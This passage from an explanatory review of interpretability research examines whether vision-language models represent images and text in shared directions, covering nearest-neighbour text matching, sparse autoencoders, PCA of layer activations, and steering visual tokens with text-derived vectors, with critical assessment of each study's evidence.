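The second experiment also shows that the resemblance comes from the task the connector is trained on. The connector learned to produce word-like tokens when it had to support captions, but mostly didn't when the task only required one of two words as an answer. Models with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, scored about as well as the rest, so the vision encoder doesn't need training on text. Replacing the connector with a single linear map also hardly changed the result.

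At first, the method seemed to work poorly in some existing models, averaging only 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL 32B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They fixed this by standardising visual tokens and text separately, subtracting each group's average in each dimension and dividing by its standard deviation. Scores then stayed at roughly 50–80% in all layers.

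This correction is similar to centring each modality in the cat and dog example. There, subtracting each modality's average from its own vectors leaves (0, 1, 0) for both versions of "cat" and raises their cosine from 0.04 to 1. So the improvement is consistent with the two groups sharing directions but having different averages.

Visual tokens entering the language model were usually closest to text from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to text at the input. This agrees with the claim by Fan and colleagues that useful visual tokens match the middle layers best. However, hub neighbours could also affect which layer seems closest. In one model, the nearest text came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer, which would be surprising if each token were matching on its content.

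Even a perfect match would show only a resemblance. Krojer and colleagues say they didn't test whether the matches affect what a model writes.

### Which features do images and text share?

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison because they can show whether an image and text about it activate the same feature. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) took autoencoders trained only on text and applied them to visual tokens. They connected a CLIP encoder to the language model Gemma 2 2B with a linear map and trained only that map, so the text features still described the language model accurately.

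The researchers tracked how well the text features could reconstruct the visual tokens, how many features were active, and whether the descriptions of the strongest features matched the image. All three measures levelled off at around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that visual tokens become expressed in the model's text features only in the middle to late layers.

The reconstruction error depends on the length of tokens as well as their direction. It is a squared distance, so if visual tokens are ten times as long as text tokens, the same relative error produces a value 100 times as large. Part of the poor reconstruction in early layers could therefore come from long tokens. The feature descriptions are more convincing evidence because they involve the content of the image, although the test covered only the three strongest features in each image.

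This late match seems to contradict the LatentLens results, where tokens had fitting words from the start. The results probably differ because an autoencoder for layer 2 contains only the features of layer-2 text, while LatentLens can match a token in layer 2 with text from layer 16. If visual tokens resemble middle-layer text when they enter the model, the early autoencoders should fail to match them and LatentLens should succeed.

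*Line of Sight* trained its autoencoders on both visual and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Human raters described which images and which text activated each feature, and counted the feature as shared if the two descriptions matched. Most features in the earlier layers were not shared, but the shared proportion rose with depth. The raters examined only 25 features in each of five layers, so the trend is more reliable than any exact percentage. An exploratory test in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also found overlap in LLaVA-1.5. For most of the ImageNet classes examined, images and text for the same class activated some of the same features.

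### Do images and text merge in later layers?

Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, used PCA to look for the same trend. They trained models on the same data but supplied the image in different ways. In one design, the visual tokens enter with the text and pass through every layer, as in most vision-language models. In two others, each layer receives a new set of visual vectors from its own connector, and the language model never updates these vectors.

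They combined the image and text vectors from each layer and plotted three principal components, using models built on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. In models that took in visual tokens alongside the text, the two groups of vectors formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged by the final layers. In the other designs, the groups stayed separate in every layer.

The second result is almost inevitable, because those visual vectors come from the encoder by a new route at every layer and so can't gradually move towards the text. In one of the two designs, the language model also has separate attention weights for them, so they don't need to share any directions with text.

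The merging is more interesting, but a plot of three components can't establish it, because the directions with the most variance may have little to do with shared concepts. In the cat and dog example, the first component separates images from words and accounts for 93% of the variance, while the shared cat–dog direction accounts for only 7%. With thousands of concepts instead of two, a direction like the cat–dog one probably wouldn't be among the three components plotted.

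The gap can also disappear from a plot without getting smaller. If three directions unrelated to the gap have more variance than the gap in a later layer, a PCA of that layer would show those three, and images and text would overlap. We can't rule this out because the paper's main text doesn't give each component's share of the variance. It would help to measure, in the full space, the distance between the image and text averages relative to the spread within each group, and the cosines between matching image and text differences, such as cat minus dog.

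A model can also use visual tokens that stay far from the text. One design without merging performed nearly as well as the standard one on many tasks, though it did worse on video and on reading text in images. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that merging helps with reading. But the standard design also lets visual tokens exchange information inside the language model, which could by itself explain why it did better.

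### Steering vision with vectors made from text

If images and text share directions, a vector made only from text should be able to change how a model describes an image. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed this with colour in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took the direction for "red" from a text-trained sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and added it to the visual tokens of a plain yellow-orange image in PaliGemma 2 10B, a vision-language model built on Gemma 2 9B. As they increased the strength of the added vector, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

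They also tried to improve accuracy. For spatial relations, they averaged the hidden states of words that express such relations and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences. They added this vector to the text tokens, the visual tokens or both, after choosing the layer and strength on separate questions. The table shows accuracy on 150 spatial questions from CV-Bench.

| Model | No edit | Text tokens | Visual tokens | Both |
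|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement came from editing the text tokens. Editing only the visual tokens gave four more correct answers in one model, five more in another and one fewer in the third. These differences are too small to show that a text vector improves the visual tokens.

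The method also improved results on other datasets, by 7.6 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in counting simple shapes, where Idefics3 went from 59.8% to 94.0%. This jump is suspiciously large, and the unedited model had scored higher (66.5%) on a harder version of the same task. The vector may therefore have corrected something other than perception, such as how the model answered. The researchers chose which tokens to edit separately for each dataset, so the gains aren't specific to visual tokens.

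A more basic limit is that the spatial vector combines words for all kinds of relations, so it represents something like "this is about position" and doesn't distinguish "left" from "right". A vector for attributes also improved PaliGemma 2 3B's spatial answers, which suggests the effect is fairly general.

Emotions provide a better test because the vectors stand for specific answers. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) made vectors for six emotions in Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B and Ministral 3 8B, once from written stories and once from images. In each case, they subtracted the average of the six emotions. The text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31.

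They then added each vector to the visual tokens while the model processed an image of a face. In Qwen3-VL, image vectors raised the log probability of the intended emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other emotions by 1.43 on average. Text vectors had similar effects in all three models, while random vectors of the same length did almost nothing. In Qwen3-VL, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the faces but the predicted gender for only 2%, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

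It may seem odd that vectors with such low cosines have similar effects, but this can easily happen. Suppose that only one direction, s, affects the answer. If the text vector and the image vector each have a cosine of 0.5 with s and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Both vectors have equal components along s, so they have the same effect. The rest of each vector could reflect the style of the stories or the lighting of the photos. Low cosines between image and text vectors therefore don't rule out a shared direction.

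However, steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses this direction to recognise faces. The edit adds a signal for "anger" at the visual tokens, which may influence later words just as the same signal from text would. Xing and colleagues also removed the directions spanned by the six emotion vectors, which harmed emotion recognition much more than removing the same number of random directions. This kind of removal test is the best evidence that the model normally uses the directions. If the vectors come from text, it also tests whether images and text share them.

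*Line of Sight* tried to change one ImageNet class into another in LLaVA-NeXT. Vectors made from images worked, but vectors made from the class names did no better than random ones. The paper suggests that text features appear in the visual tokens only in later layers, after the model has stopped using those tokens to write its description.

Depth may be only part of the explanation. In *Through the LENS* (2026), moving visual tokens in layer 8 of a LLaVA model towards clusters made up mostly of text worked nearly as well as moving them towards visual clusters. The source of the vectors could matter too. *Line of Sight* used class names, while the emotion vectors were averaged over many stories, which should remove more accidental details. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) covers models that produce both images and text, and reports that vectors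 from the other modality need to be stronger, as we would expect if only part of each vector is shared.

Researchers could directly test whether text and images share a left–right direction by using sentences that differ only in the words "left" and "right". They could subtract the average hidden state for "left" from the average for "right", compare the resulting text vector with a left–right vector from images in the same layer, and add the text vector to the visual tokens of one object. If the direction is shared, "left" answers should change to "right" more often than with random vectors of the same length, and answers about above and below should stay the same.
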